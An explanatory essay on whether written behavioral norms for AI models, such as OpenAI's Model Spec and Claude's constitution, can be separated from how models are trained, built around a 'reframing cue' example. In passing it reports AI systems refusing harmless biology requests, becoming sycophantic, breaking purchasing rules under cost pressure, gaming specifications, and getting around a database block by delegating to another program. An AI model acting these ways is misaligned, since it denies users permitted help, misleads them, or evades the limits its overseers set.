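# Can behavioral norms for AI models be specified independently of the training method?

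## What it means for a norm to be independent of its implementation

A norm is a developer's written statement of how a language model should behave, such as "do not diagnose illnesses" or "include one reframing cue". An implementation is the method the developer uses to make the model follow the norm. The developer can put the norm in the instructions the model receives before each conversation, train the model further until it follows the norm without being told to, or have a second program check the responses before anyone reads them.

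A developer may write a norm before choosing a training method, or change methods from one model to the next. In both cases, the developer assumes that the norm keeps its meaning when the method changes. That depends on what counts as "the same norm", which is easier to work out with a small example than with a whole code of conduct.

### The running example

To psychologists, "reframing", or cognitive reappraisal, means changing how you interpret a situation to change how you feel about it. A reframing cue is a sentence that offers someone another way to see the situation they describe. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to follow the norm "include one reframing cue", and a user writes: "My manager rewrote my whole report the night before the meeting. She obviously thinks I'm useless."

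A response that follows the norm might read: "That must have stung after all the work you put in. Managers often rewrite things at the last minute because they are nervous about presenting them, so this may have more to do with her nerves than with your ability." A response that follows it only in form might read: "That must have stung after all the work you put in. Try to see it from another angle: every setback is an opportunity to grow."

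Both contain a sentence that looks like a reframe. The second one would fit equally well after a divorce or a failed driving test, and it doesn't address the belief that upset the user, that the manager thinks she is useless. In *Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction* (2023), participants who saw several model-written reframes of one thought chose highly specific ones 43.1% more often than less specific ones.

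Models do tend to offer support by formula. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) labeled the phrases in 303 model responses and 290 human ones with ten "tactics", including reappraisal. One fixed ordering of tactics matched 83% to 90% of the responses from three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5) and 40% of the human ones. In that ordering, reappraisal is one of four tactics that can fill a slot between blocks of advice. These models are old by now, and the study tracked the order of tactics rather than how good each reappraisal was. Still, a model that offers a reappraisal because it has reached a certain point in its response could easily satisfy the wording of the norm with a stock phrase.

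### What the wording leaves open

The phrase "include one reframing cue" does not specify what counts as a cue. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the more careful tests. Raters first decide whether the reply offers a different explanation, cause or perspective, or invites the person to consider one. If it does, they grade the reappraisal from 1 to 4. Grade 2 is for a reply that invites other explanations without supplying any, grade 3 for a specific alternative, and grade 4 for a reinterpretation worked out over several sentences. The stock phrase about setbacks is hard to grade. It offers a perspective of sorts, so a rater could well answer yes to the first question, but grade 1 is described as a reply that makes no attempt at reappraisal.

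Other researchers define a reframe differently. The chatbot in *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) asked users questions meant to lead them to a new view, and by design never supplied a reframing itself. Its questions might pass the yes-or-no test, but they would fail any test that requires the model to provide the alternative. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which a reframe shifts the explanation of a bad event away from internal, lasting and general causes toward external, passing and specific ones. The sentence about the manager's nerves fits that definition, while "You may learn something from her edits" probably does not, even though many people would call it a reframe.

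People disagree even when they have a written test. In the study by Chi and colleagues, two clinically trained raters reached an agreement of 0.69 on reframing, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The reframing score also covers psychological explanation and pushback against blame. Raters without clinical training agreed far less, and their majority vote caught only 67% of the instances that both experts had marked. Two developers using identical wording would therefore teach somewhat different norms if one hired crowd workers to label training examples and the other hired clinicians.

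"One" is also ambiguous. It may mean exactly one or at least one, and the count depends on the unit. A three-sentence reinterpretation is one cue if we count ideas and three if we count sentences.

The norm's scope also needs to be settled. Read literally, it applies even when a user asks, "When is the next train to Leeds?", so the model should add that a wait on the platform can be a welcome pause. Hardly any developer would want that. A prompt for a supportive chatbot in *SAGE* (2026) includes the opposite rule, on the ground that answering a practical question with an emotional reframe is dismissive. Sensible people will disagree about messages that fall between the manager example and the train question, such as "They cancelled my train again, when is the next one?"

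Models fill such gaps by guessing. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, left requirements out of prompts and checked whether models still met them. In 41.1% of cases, a model met the missing requirement more than 98% of the time. For conditional requirements, which apply only to some inputs, the figure was 22.9%. The guesses also changed between model versions. One minor update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text when the prompt did not ask for it. Stronger models guessed better in these tests, so current ones would probably score higher. But "reframe only when someone is upset" is a conditional requirement, the kind that models guessed least well.

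### Requirement and specification

*Specification overfitting in NLP systems* (Luz de Araujo, 2025) uses a distinction from the software engineer Michael Jackson. A requirement is what a system should achieve in the world, and a specification puts that requirement into a concrete form that developers can measure and train on. One example in the dissertation is a chatbot that should not discriminate by gender. Developers cannot measure that directly, so they might specify that the chatbot give equal probability to a doctor being male or female, and test this on a dataset. The specification overlooks people who are neither, along with subtler kinds of bias. A chatbot that chose its words at random would also get a perfect score. This is a case of specification gaming, which means meeting a specification as written while defeating its purpose.

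*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) gives an older, stricter account, using the example of software for a zoo turnstile. The requirement is that nobody enters without paying and that anyone who has paid may enter. The computer cannot detect a person entering, but it can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock it. The engineer therefore has to restate the requirement in terms of coins, pushes and locks. This restatement is justified because a visitor must push the barrier before entering, and nobody can push it while it is locked.

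In the reframing case, the requirement is that the user comes to think more flexibly about what happened with her manager, but the model has access only to text. Linking the two requires assuming that someone who reads another explanation will consider it, which is much less certain than a fact about a barrier. Chi and colleagues measured what responses contained and say explicitly that they did not measure any effect on readers. Jackson and Zave treat a specification as sufficient to achieve the requirement, but a specification of reframing can only be a proxy in Luz de Araujo's sense, one that can fail to capture the requirement.

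The norm falls between a requirement and a specification. One possible specification is "If the user describes a situation that upsets them, the response contains exactly one sentence that supplies another explanation of that situation and refers to a detail the user gave." This wording excludes the stock phrase and the train timetable. Another developer could just as reasonably accept questions or allow two cues.

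Tighter wording helps judges agree on how to apply a rule. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025), a panel of models judged whether responses in 5,000 scenarios complied with written rules. The models agreed significantly more often after the researchers revised the ambiguous rules.

Engineers have long doubted that anyone can finish a specification before choosing a method. The textbook chapter *What are requirements?* recommends describing a problem separately from its solutions, but adds that this is impossible in practice for most systems. *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* disputes that specification should be complete before implementation starts. The reframing norm presents the same difficulty, because a developer may not think of train timetables until a model has reframed one.

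### Five implementations and a notation

Developers have five main ways to make a model follow the norm.

- Prompting: the developer writes the norm into the system prompt, the instructions that precede the conversation. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output, stay the same.
- Training on examples: the developer collects user messages paired with responses that contain a good reframing cue, and fine-tunes the model to produce responses like them. The norm itself need not appear anywhere in the training data.
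- Training on principles: the developer trains the model on material derived from a written statement of the norm, often with the reasons behind it. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a copy of the model criticizes a response in light of a written principle, the model revises the response, and the developer trains on the revisions.
- Rewarding: people or a judge model score the model's own responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, the researchers scored several candidate reframes for each prompt and fine-tuned the model to prefer the best over the worst.
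- Filtering: a classifier, a separate model that flags responses which break the norm, reads each response before the user does. The system then blocks a flagged response or sends it back for another attempt.

Let x be the user's message, y the response and f the model. A prompted model produces y = f(s, x), where s is the system prompt and f has fixed weights. A trained model produces y = f′(x), where f′ is the model with new weights. When the developer trains on examples, the new weights minimize the average error over pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of messages and example answers. A filtered model produces y = g(f(x)), where g combines the classifier with whatever the system does to a flagged response.

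Three of the five methods share the formula f′(x), but f′ differs among them because training on examples, principles or rewards changes the weights differently. The filter's formula is slightly simplified, since a classifier needs x as well as f(x) as input to tell an upset user from a traveler. Models also usually generate their words partly at random, so one x can yield many different y, and any comparison has to cover many responses.

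### Three senses of independence

The weakest claim, independence of statement, is that a developer can state the norm without naming a method. "Include one reframing cue" meets this condition, but "block any response that the classifier scores below 0.8" does not. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes this kind of claim when it calls the company's document of intended behavior "an interface, not an implementation".

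Independence of compliance is the behavioral claim that two implementations follow the norm equally often on a given set of messages, within a margin chosen in advance. Let c(x, y) be 1 if response y to message x meets the specification and 0 otherwise. An implementation's compliance rate on a set D of messages is the average of c over D. Two models with the same rate, say 90%, can still fail on entirely different messages.

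Independence of generalization is the strictest kind. The two implementations must also behave alike on messages unlike those in D and have the same side effects, meaning changes in behavior that the norm did not require.

The reframing norm can be stated independently of its implementation even when compliance with it depends on the implementation. Suppose D contains 100 complaints about work and 100 questions about train times. A prompted model takes its instruction literally and adds a cue to all 200 responses. A model fine-tuned only on replies to upset people adds a cue when responding to the 100 complaints and answers the train questions without one. If the specification covers every message, the prompted model complies 100% of the time and the fine-tuned model 50%. If it covers only upset users and forbids cues elsewhere, the prompted model complies 50% of the time and the fine-tuned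 model 100%. The norm's wording mentions no training method in either case, and it does not determine which model followed it better.

Models with equal compliance can likewise generalize differently. Suppose D contains only the complaints about work, and the same two models each comply on 95 of 100. Now a user writes that her partner hit her. The trained model has learned from hundreds of examples that the other person was probably under stress, and offers that explanation. The prompted model drops the cue and talks about her safety. The roles could just as well be reversed, and scores on the work complaints would not show which model does what. Machine learning researchers call the general problem underspecification. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo et al., 2024) notes that predictors with the same test accuracy can differ widely on single cases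 and on properties that the test does not cover.

Chi and colleagues found side effects when they gave GPT-5.6 a two-sentence prompt casting it as a licensed therapist. Across nearly 3,000 Reddit posts, the model's reframing score was 0.22 standard deviations higher than without the prompt, although the prompt did not mention reframing. The prompt also raised soothing by 0.48 and lowered agreement with the user's version of events by 0.10, so a developer who used it to get more reframing would get those changes too. A prompt casting the model as a close friend lowered reframing and raised agreement. Untrained raters still found the therapist and friend responses about equally helpful, rating them 2.78 and 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4.

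*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) fine-tuned models on responses rewritten in a warmer style. The rewriting instructions required every factual detail to be preserved, but the warmer models were still less reliable and more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users.

Two implementations could be independent in all three senses and still fail the user. Both models might add "every setback is an opportunity to grow" to every reply about a bad day, in familiar and unfamiliar situations, with identical side effects. The choice of method would then make no difference, but the woman whose report was rewritten would still believe that her manager thinks she is useless.

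## What published model specs say about implementation

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published a long document, generally called a model spec, describing how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and Microsoft calls its document a code of conduct. The companies differ on how closely the text should depend on training. OpenAI tries to leave training out of its document, Anthropic writes its document partly for use in training, and Microsoft released a draft for comment before training any model on it.

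### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has published versions of its Model Spec since 2024, and in March 2026 it explained how it writes them. It calls the Spec an interface, a term from software engineering. An interface describes what a program does for its users but not how it does it, so engineers can rewrite the program's internals without affecting those users. OpenAI likewise tries to leave out internal token formats (how it packages text for the model) and the exact training recipe for a behavior, because those may change when the desired behavior does not.

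OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for people, including its own staff, users, outside researchers and policymakers. A user annoyed by a response can check whether OpenAI intended it. Lawyers, engineers and policy staff inside the company can argue over one text, and dozens of people have written parts of it. Testers can use it as a list of behaviors to check, and OpenAI released its own tests, Model Spec Evals, alongside the March explanation.

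Each policy in the Spec has an authority level. Users and developers cannot override the hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions. Defaults apply until someone asks for something else. Some policies come with a short example that pairs an acceptable response with a violation, often for a request near the boundary. The reframing norm would fit this format as a default. The woman with the rewritten report could switch it off by saying she only wanted to vent. The response about her manager's nerves could serve as the acceptable example and the line about setbacks as the violation. The entry would not need to mention fine-tuning or rewards.

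OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the Spec, and it gives four causes. For the reframing norm, they might look like this:

- Training lags behind the text. OpenAI usually aims to write the Spec zero to three months ahead of its models, so the norm could appear there before any model had learned it.
- Training teaches something else by accident. If raters prefer soothing responses, a model may learn to comfort the user and drop the alternative explanation.
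- Training cannot cover every situation. The examples may all concern jobs and friendships, and then someone writes about a dispute over a will.
- The model generalizes in an unintended way. It may have learned to excuse whoever upset the user, which works for nervous managers and fails for violent partners.

Apart from the time lag, these failures depend heavily on the developer's choice of data and rewards, so a different method would probably produce different failures. OpenAI also says that no single method teaches everything in the Spec. Following instructions, keeping to safety boundaries, having a certain personality and expressing the right degree of uncertainty often require different techniques and fail in different ways. OpenAI is therefore claiming only what the previous section called independence of statement. Nothing in its account implies that two methods would produce equal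 compliance, let alone the same behavior in unfamiliar situations.

### Traces of training in the Spec

Even the modest claim does not hold for every sentence of the document. One policy advised earlier models to show their work before answering hard problems that involve calculation. OpenAI says its current models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The company gives the policy as an example of text that made up for "insufficient intelligence" in its models. The requirement was a correct answer, and writing out the steps was a way to get one from models that might otherwise skip them.

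The reframing norm could be a similar patch. A developer might write it because the current model agrees with whatever gloomy explanation a user offers. If later training removes this tendency, the norm becomes unnecessary, and it may even do harm by adding a formulaic cue to responses that already contain a good one.

Other policies make up for information the model lacks, and these would still apply if the training method changed. A model cannot tell from one message whether the woman's manager has bullied her for years, however well a developer trains it.

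Some clauses in the Spec concern OpenAI's own conduct. The company promises never to use system messages to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It also says that it does not intend to optimize responses for revenue, or for time on the site that does not benefit the user. These promises restrict the method, so no one could check them by comparing a response with the text. Suppose OpenAI rewarded a model for keeping people in the app, and the model learned to write excellent reframes because users came back for them. Every response would satisfy the reframing norm, but the training would still break the promise about time on the site.

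The overview in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) is mainly for human readers, but OpenAI describes the rest as "direct instructions to the model". The two descriptions are compatible, just as a traffic law can be addressed to drivers and still be debated by legislators. But the exact wording starts to matter once a model learns from the text. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) describes deliberative alignment, a technique that teaches models to reason explicitly through written safety specifications before they respond. OpenAI names the same technique as a partial remedy for unintended generalization. For behaviors that OpenAI teaches this way, the specification text is part of the implementation.

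The models also affect what the Spec says. When training produces behavior that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug, but may fix it by changing either the behavior or the Spec. OpenAI also tries not to write far beyond what it can soon train, so it would probably leave out a norm it had no idea how to teach, however desirable.

OpenAI revised the document again on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the company's guidance around five values: being faithful to people's intentions, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI also dropped much of the detailed style guidance. The company said that its models did not yet fully reflect the new text and that it was exploring training methods to help them internalize it, according to a Reuters report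 summarized in 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). OpenAI settled on the text while it was still looking for a training method, as one would expect if the spec is an interface.

However, OpenAI justifies the revision by arguing that smarter models, which take more consequential actions, need to exercise judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The level of detail in the Spec therefore depends on how capable the models are. A developer with a weaker model might still need the style rules that OpenAI has dropped.

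The new text also shows how much a general value leaves open. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. That could support the reframing norm, but it could also support simply hearing an upset person out. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage closer to the running example, about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise such considerations "when appropriate" and help the user reflect, without deciding for them. Whoever trains the model has to decide when doing so is appropriate. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in hard cases.

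### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published the current version of *Claude's Constitution*, which covers its Claude family of models, in January 2026. The company says it wrote the document "with Claude as its primary audience" and prioritized precision over making it accessible to human readers. The document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behavior. It is also the final authority on what Anthropic wants Claude to be, and the company aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it.

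Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution in Constitutional AI, a method of self-criticism and revision. Anthropic also chose some of the constitution's wording for its likely effect on a model. It gives two reasons for describing Claude with human terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom". It expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because so much of Claude's training consists of human text, and it thinks that encouraging some human-like qualities may be desirable. The first reason would not apply to a model that had learned from something other than human writing.

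Anthropic wants the public to read the constitution too. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, told Lawfare that without such a document people cannot always tell whether a model's bad behavior was intended or a mistake. OpenAI gives almost the same reason for publishing its Spec. But the companies had different readers in mind while drafting. Askell said Anthropic wrote the whole constitution to Claude because the document plays a strong role in training.

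Published model specs also differ over rules. Anthropic told Fortune that models need to understand why the company wants certain behavior, because to show good judgment in new situations they must apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules. Anthropic keeps rigid rules for a short list of absolute prohibitions. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's example of a rule that can backfire is "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". A model trained on this rule might come to act as if it cares more about checking boxes than about helping people.

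"Include one reframing cue" is that kind of rule. By Anthropic's reasoning, a developer who trains a model to add a cue to every response may also teach it that form matters more than the person, and the model could apply that lesson in conversations about tax or travel. This prediction is about how training generalizes. A developer who put the same rule in a system prompt would leave the weights unchanged, so the model could not carry the lesson into conversations without the prompt. If Anthropic is right, whether the reframing norm is well written depends partly on whether the developer plans to train on it or put it in a prompt.

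An explained version might read: "People who are hurt often settle on the most painful explanation. When it would help, offer another one that fits what they have told you, because they may not be able to see it themselves." In training on principles, this text and the short rule would have different effects, even though a human reader could take them as the same idea. A model criticizing its own draft using the short rule would check for a cue, while a model using the longer text would have to consider whether a cue helps. The revised responses would differ, and so would the weights after training on them.

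The best wording also seems to depend on the model. Zhang and colleagues cite C3AI, a 2025 study of how to design constitutions. It found that positive or negative framing, level of abstraction and specificity of the principles all significantly affected how well alignment worked. These patterns were reversed between base models, which have learned only from general text, and fine-tuned models. A developer therefore cannot pick the best phrasing before choosing the model.

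The preference for explanation also changes who determines what a norm means. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as "drive with reasonable care". The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* presents the constitution as mostly a set of standards, and treats that choice as much more than a matter of drafting style. Courts work out what a legal standard requires case by case, whereas in training the model does this when it criticizes a draft, along with any people or judge models that score the results.

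Still, the constitution does not tell another developer how to turn its text into training data or how long to train on it. Anthropic wrote it for its general-purpose models and says that some of its specialized models do not fully fit it. Anthropic has given up its copyright in the constitution, as OpenAI did for an earlier version of its Spec in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). Any developer may paste either document into a system prompt or use it to instruct a judge model, but a passage that Anthropic worded for training might have a weaker or different effect as a prompt.

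Publishing a spec may itself make it part of training. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, argues that the constitution and discussion of it will spread through the data that Anthropic and other companies use to train later models, and that there is no clean way to filter it out. If so, the same applies to OpenAI's Spec, whatever its intended audience. One would have to measure how much this exposure changes a model's behavior.

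### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft AI had not yet used its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in training when THE Journal reported on it in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft released the 37-page draft in September 2026 to guide the development of its models in 2027 and beyond. In Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, describes the code as a constitution of sorts for future models. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and it requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

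Microsoft asked for feedback on these principles (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). People can respond sensibly without knowing how the company will train its models. A hospital, for instance, might object that stopping a task halfway can also do damage.

They cannot predict how the models will behave. Suppose a database refuses a model's request and the model asks a second program, which has access, to fetch the data. Depending on the training examples, the model might learn that this is sensible teamwork or that it is working around the rules. OpenAI dealt with a case like this in its October revision, which, as Mowshowitz notes, tells the model not to get around restrictions by delegating. Microsoft could add a similar sentence, but it will have to decide many such cases while building its training data, whether or not it writes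 the decisions down.

### What happens when principles conflict

Zhang and colleagues looked for such undecided cases by sampling 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier researchers had identified in real conversations with Claude. They had three models write user requests that put the two values in a pair in conflict, along with variants in which the user favored one of the values. In one request, the user wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs, with no caveats, for a board meeting in 30 minutes. They generated more than 410,000 requests in total, and the main analysis covers about 300,000 of them.

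Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded. For each value in a request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses from 0, strongly against the value, to 6, strongly for it, and an automated step matched each actual response to a point on the scale. The researchers then computed

D = max(σ₁, σ₂),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the two values. They counted disagreement as high from D = 1.5, a level reached, for example, when half the models score 5 and the other half score 2. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and on more than 70,000 most of the models diverged substantially.

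Much of this is unsurprising, since the four companies do not train their models to follow the same document. Comparing the five OpenAI models is more informative, because OpenAI trained them all to follow one Spec. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the full text and rated each response as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. In the table, a model fails if a majority of the judges rated its response non-compliant or ambiguous.

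| Requests (1,000 in each group) | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

We would expect more models to fail when their responses vary more. The right-hand column is more surprising, because joint failure became 4.6 times as common even though we would expect at least one of five quite different approaches to be acceptable. The researchers take this as a sign that the text of the spec itself is at fault, and their reading of individual cases supports this. For example, some requests sought information that could serve either research or harm, so a model had to break either the principle "assume best intentions" by refusing or a safety principle by helping.

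In other cases the Spec's text was too loose for a reader to know which response to expect. A user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defense, and all five models declined to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others only refused, but the judges passed all five responses.

The judges also disagreed with each other, with an agreement score of only 0.42, where 0 is chance. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote it. The judge o3 passed the response because it found no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it on the grounds that leaving out established theories made it less accurate. Developers also use models like these to score responses during training, so a developer who used o3 would reward the curriculum and one who used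 Claude 4 Sonnet would penalize it, even if both used the same Spec.

The study does not isolate the effect of the training method. The five OpenAI models also differ in size, age and data, and when all of them fail, the cause may be a shared mistake in training. The researchers designed the requests to provoke conflict, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI has since rewritten parts of the Spec. A comparison of two Claude models comes closer to isolating method. Claude 4 Opus refused many harmless biology requests that Claude 4 Sonnet answered, including one for a study plan in synthetic biology. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a classifier that Anthropic had added to Opus. In that case the filter, rather than a different norm, changed what users received.

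### Whether to leave the method out

The best argument for a method-neutral text is that people can judge training against it. If a company defined good behavior as whatever its current reward produces, no training result could count as a failure. With a separate text, a user whose model says "every setback is an opportunity to grow" can object that it broke the norm on reframing, whatever produced the sentence. The company then has to fix the model or change the norm in public.

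A spec that describes behavior rather than training methods lets more people help shape it. For the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI drew on pilot studies in which about 1,000 people, few of whom could have commented usefully on a reward function, reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. Such a spec also lets a company replace its training methods, which change quickly, without reopening every argument about what its models should do.

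The argument against is that the text leaves much of the behavior undecided, and whoever implements it decides the rest out of sight. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that annotators and training algorithms must arbitrate when principles conflict or give too little guidance, which gives them substantial discretion over which responses rank higher. OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution, which needs rulings to settle cases that nobody foresaw. Courts usually publish their rulings with reasons, but the nearest equivalents in training are very large numbers of labels and scores that outsiders rarely see.

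A defender of method-neutral text can reply that the solution is to improve the text. OpenAI wants rules precise enough that one reader can write a response and another can recognize that it clearly follows or breaks them. In a study by He and colleagues, judges agreed more often after the researchers revised ambiguous rules, which suggests that this precision is achievable to some extent. More precise rules would help with the homeschool curriculum and the self-defense request.

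A better-written spec would not help with unintended generalization. Even if everyone agreed on what the reframing norm means, including how it applies to a violent partner, a trained model could still make excuses for him because of something it learned from examples about nervous managers. So the objection is strongest against using a spec to predict what a model will do, and much weaker against using it to judge what the model did.

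It does suggest that companies should publish more than the norm. The instructions for labelers and the prompts for judge models determine much of what a norm means in practice, and a company could release them without revealing its training recipe. For the reframing norm, this would show whether the company's raters count a question as a cue and whether they penalize a cue in a response about trains.

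## Putting the norm in a prompt

The quickest way to make a model follow a written norm is to paste the norm into the system prompt. The developer needs no training data and can change the norm in a minute. Prompting also seems to alter the norm less than other methods do, since the model receives the developer's own words, but how the model responds to them depends on its earlier training and the rest of its input.

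### How a system prompt works

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Software first joins the system prompt and the user's message into one sequence, with markers showing where each begins. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the sequence, and the computation runs again. A response y made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on therefore has the probability

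P(y | s, x) = P(y₁ | s, x) · P(y₂ | s, x, y₁) · P(y₃ | s, x, y₁, y₂) · …

where s is the system prompt and x the user's message. Since s appears in every factor, "include one reframing cue" can affect every word of the response to the woman whose manager rewrote her report. After "That must have stung", it might make "Managers often" a more likely continuation and "You should complain" a less likely one. Because the weights never change, the next conversation after the developer deletes the norm runs as if it had never been there.

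Nothing in this procedure makes the model obey s. A model trained only on general text continues whatever it receives, so it might follow "include one reframing cue" with the next line of a style guide. Models follow instructions because developers have fine-tuned them on instructions paired with good responses. Luz de Araujo credits this fine-tuning with making prompting possible. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes two early successes. Researchers fine-tuned a model called FLAN on more than 60 tasks, each described by an instruction. FLAN then beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tasks of kinds it had not trained on. Another group fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations and ratings to produce InstructGPT. People preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

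A developer who writes a prompt therefore relies on earlier training, often by another company. That training taught the model how literally to take instructions and whose instructions come first, which OpenAI's Spec defines through authority levels. The same sentence can affect two models differently. Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* warned customers that the Claude 4 models followed instructions more precisely than earlier ones, so people who liked the extras that older models added unasked might have to request them.

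In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) put an environmental rule into the system prompts of twelve models acting as purchasing assistants. Certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Under identical conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, and the developers' descriptions of their training did not predict which models would comply.

Compliance depended heavily on the prompt's phrasing. When the prompt said that the regulation "requires" certified vendors and added no other pressure, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When it said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, leaving the models to work out what to do, compliance ranged from 100% for Qwen 3.5 Flash to 19% for GLM 4.7 Flash.

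### Three wordings of the reframing norm

The three versions below illustrate how a developer could put the reframing norm into a prompt. The effects described are untested guesses.

The first is a bare rule: "Include one reframing cue in every response." The line about setbacks and growth might still satisfy this rule, and a model that takes instructions literally would add a cue even to the train timetable.

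The second gives a reason: "Include one reframing cue, because people who are upset often see only the most painful explanation of what happened." The model can now infer that someone asking about trains doesn't need a cue, and that a slogan won't help because it doesn't offer another explanation. It still has to judge whether a user is upset and whether the painful explanation might be correct, as it is for the user whose partner hit her.

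Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends explaining the reason for an instruction. Instead of "NEVER use ellipses", it suggests telling the model that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and cannot pronounce ellipses. The guide says that Claude can generalize from such an explanation. For example, Claude might also avoid tables, which the rule against ellipses does not cover.

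Extra context can also weaken a rule. Okamoto and colleagues tested a rule worded with "requires". When they added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, although five models stayed at 100%. The fine gave some models a reason to treat the rule as a cost to weigh. Giving a model the reason for reframing could have a similar effect. The model might conclude that a particular user already sees several explanations and leave the cue out, which would break the rule as written but might well serve its purpose.

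The third version gives the model a persona, "You are a wise counselor." It doesn't mention reframing, and a wise counselor might just as easily listen quietly, ask questions or recommend a therapist. A persona can produce some reframing, as the therapist prompt did in the study by Chi and colleagues, but a developer who looked only for cues would miss its other effects.

### Effects on norms left out of the prompt

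Developers can look for such changes with cross-specification analysis, in which they implement some norms and then measure behavior on others that the implementation left out. For instance, after prompting for reframing, the developer would test whether the chatbot still refrains from diagnosing illnesses.

In *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) applied this method to prompts and called it "cross-functional analysis". They wrote 144 short norms for four tasks: judging a sentence's sentiment, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, answering questions about a passage, and detecting hate speech. One norm was that typos in a question are irrelevant to its answer. Each norm had its own test cases.

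In the "seen" condition, the prompt contained every norm for the task. In one unseen condition, the researchers removed the norm that applied to the case. In the other, they removed all norms of the same class, such as every norm about fairness. The table shows average scores out of 100, combining results on ordinary test data and the special cases. All prompts also included a few worked examples.

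| Model (parameters) | No norms | All norms (seen) | Relevant norm removed | Whole class removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Small (80 million) | 38.3 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| Flan-T5 Base (250 million) | 56.6 | 55.0 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| Flan-T5 Large (780 million) | 60.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.9 |
| Flan-T5 XL (3 billion) | 64.1 | 65.4 | 65.3 | 65.1 |
| Zephyr (7 billion) | 47.1 | 48.8 | 48.6 | 48.7 |
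| Flan-T5 XXL (11 billion) | 64.9 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| ChatGPT (undisclosed) | 59.6 | 61.2 | 60.5 | 61.1 |

Adding the norms slightly lowered the scores of the three smallest models and raised the scores of the others, all with 3 billion parameters or more, by one to two points. No model improved on every task. Removing the relevant norm lowered the larger models' scores by less than a point, a smaller difference than earlier studies had found with fine-tuning.

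The small gap may mean that models extend the written norms to cases nobody wrote down, which would be encouraging, or that no single norm has much effect. The researchers ranked the groups of test cases by how much the norms helped or harmed them, and the ranking hardly changed when they removed each group's own norm (a correlation of 0.89, where 1 means the same order). They concluded that the whole set mattered more than even the most relevant norm in it. By analogy, deleting "include one reframing cue" from a long prompt about empathy and perspective might change very little, in which case the developer would be wrong to credit that sentence with the reframing.

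Norms also interfered with one another. Under one norm, answering "yes" to an emotionally loaded question counts as affirming the emotion, and models misapplied this norm to neutral questions.

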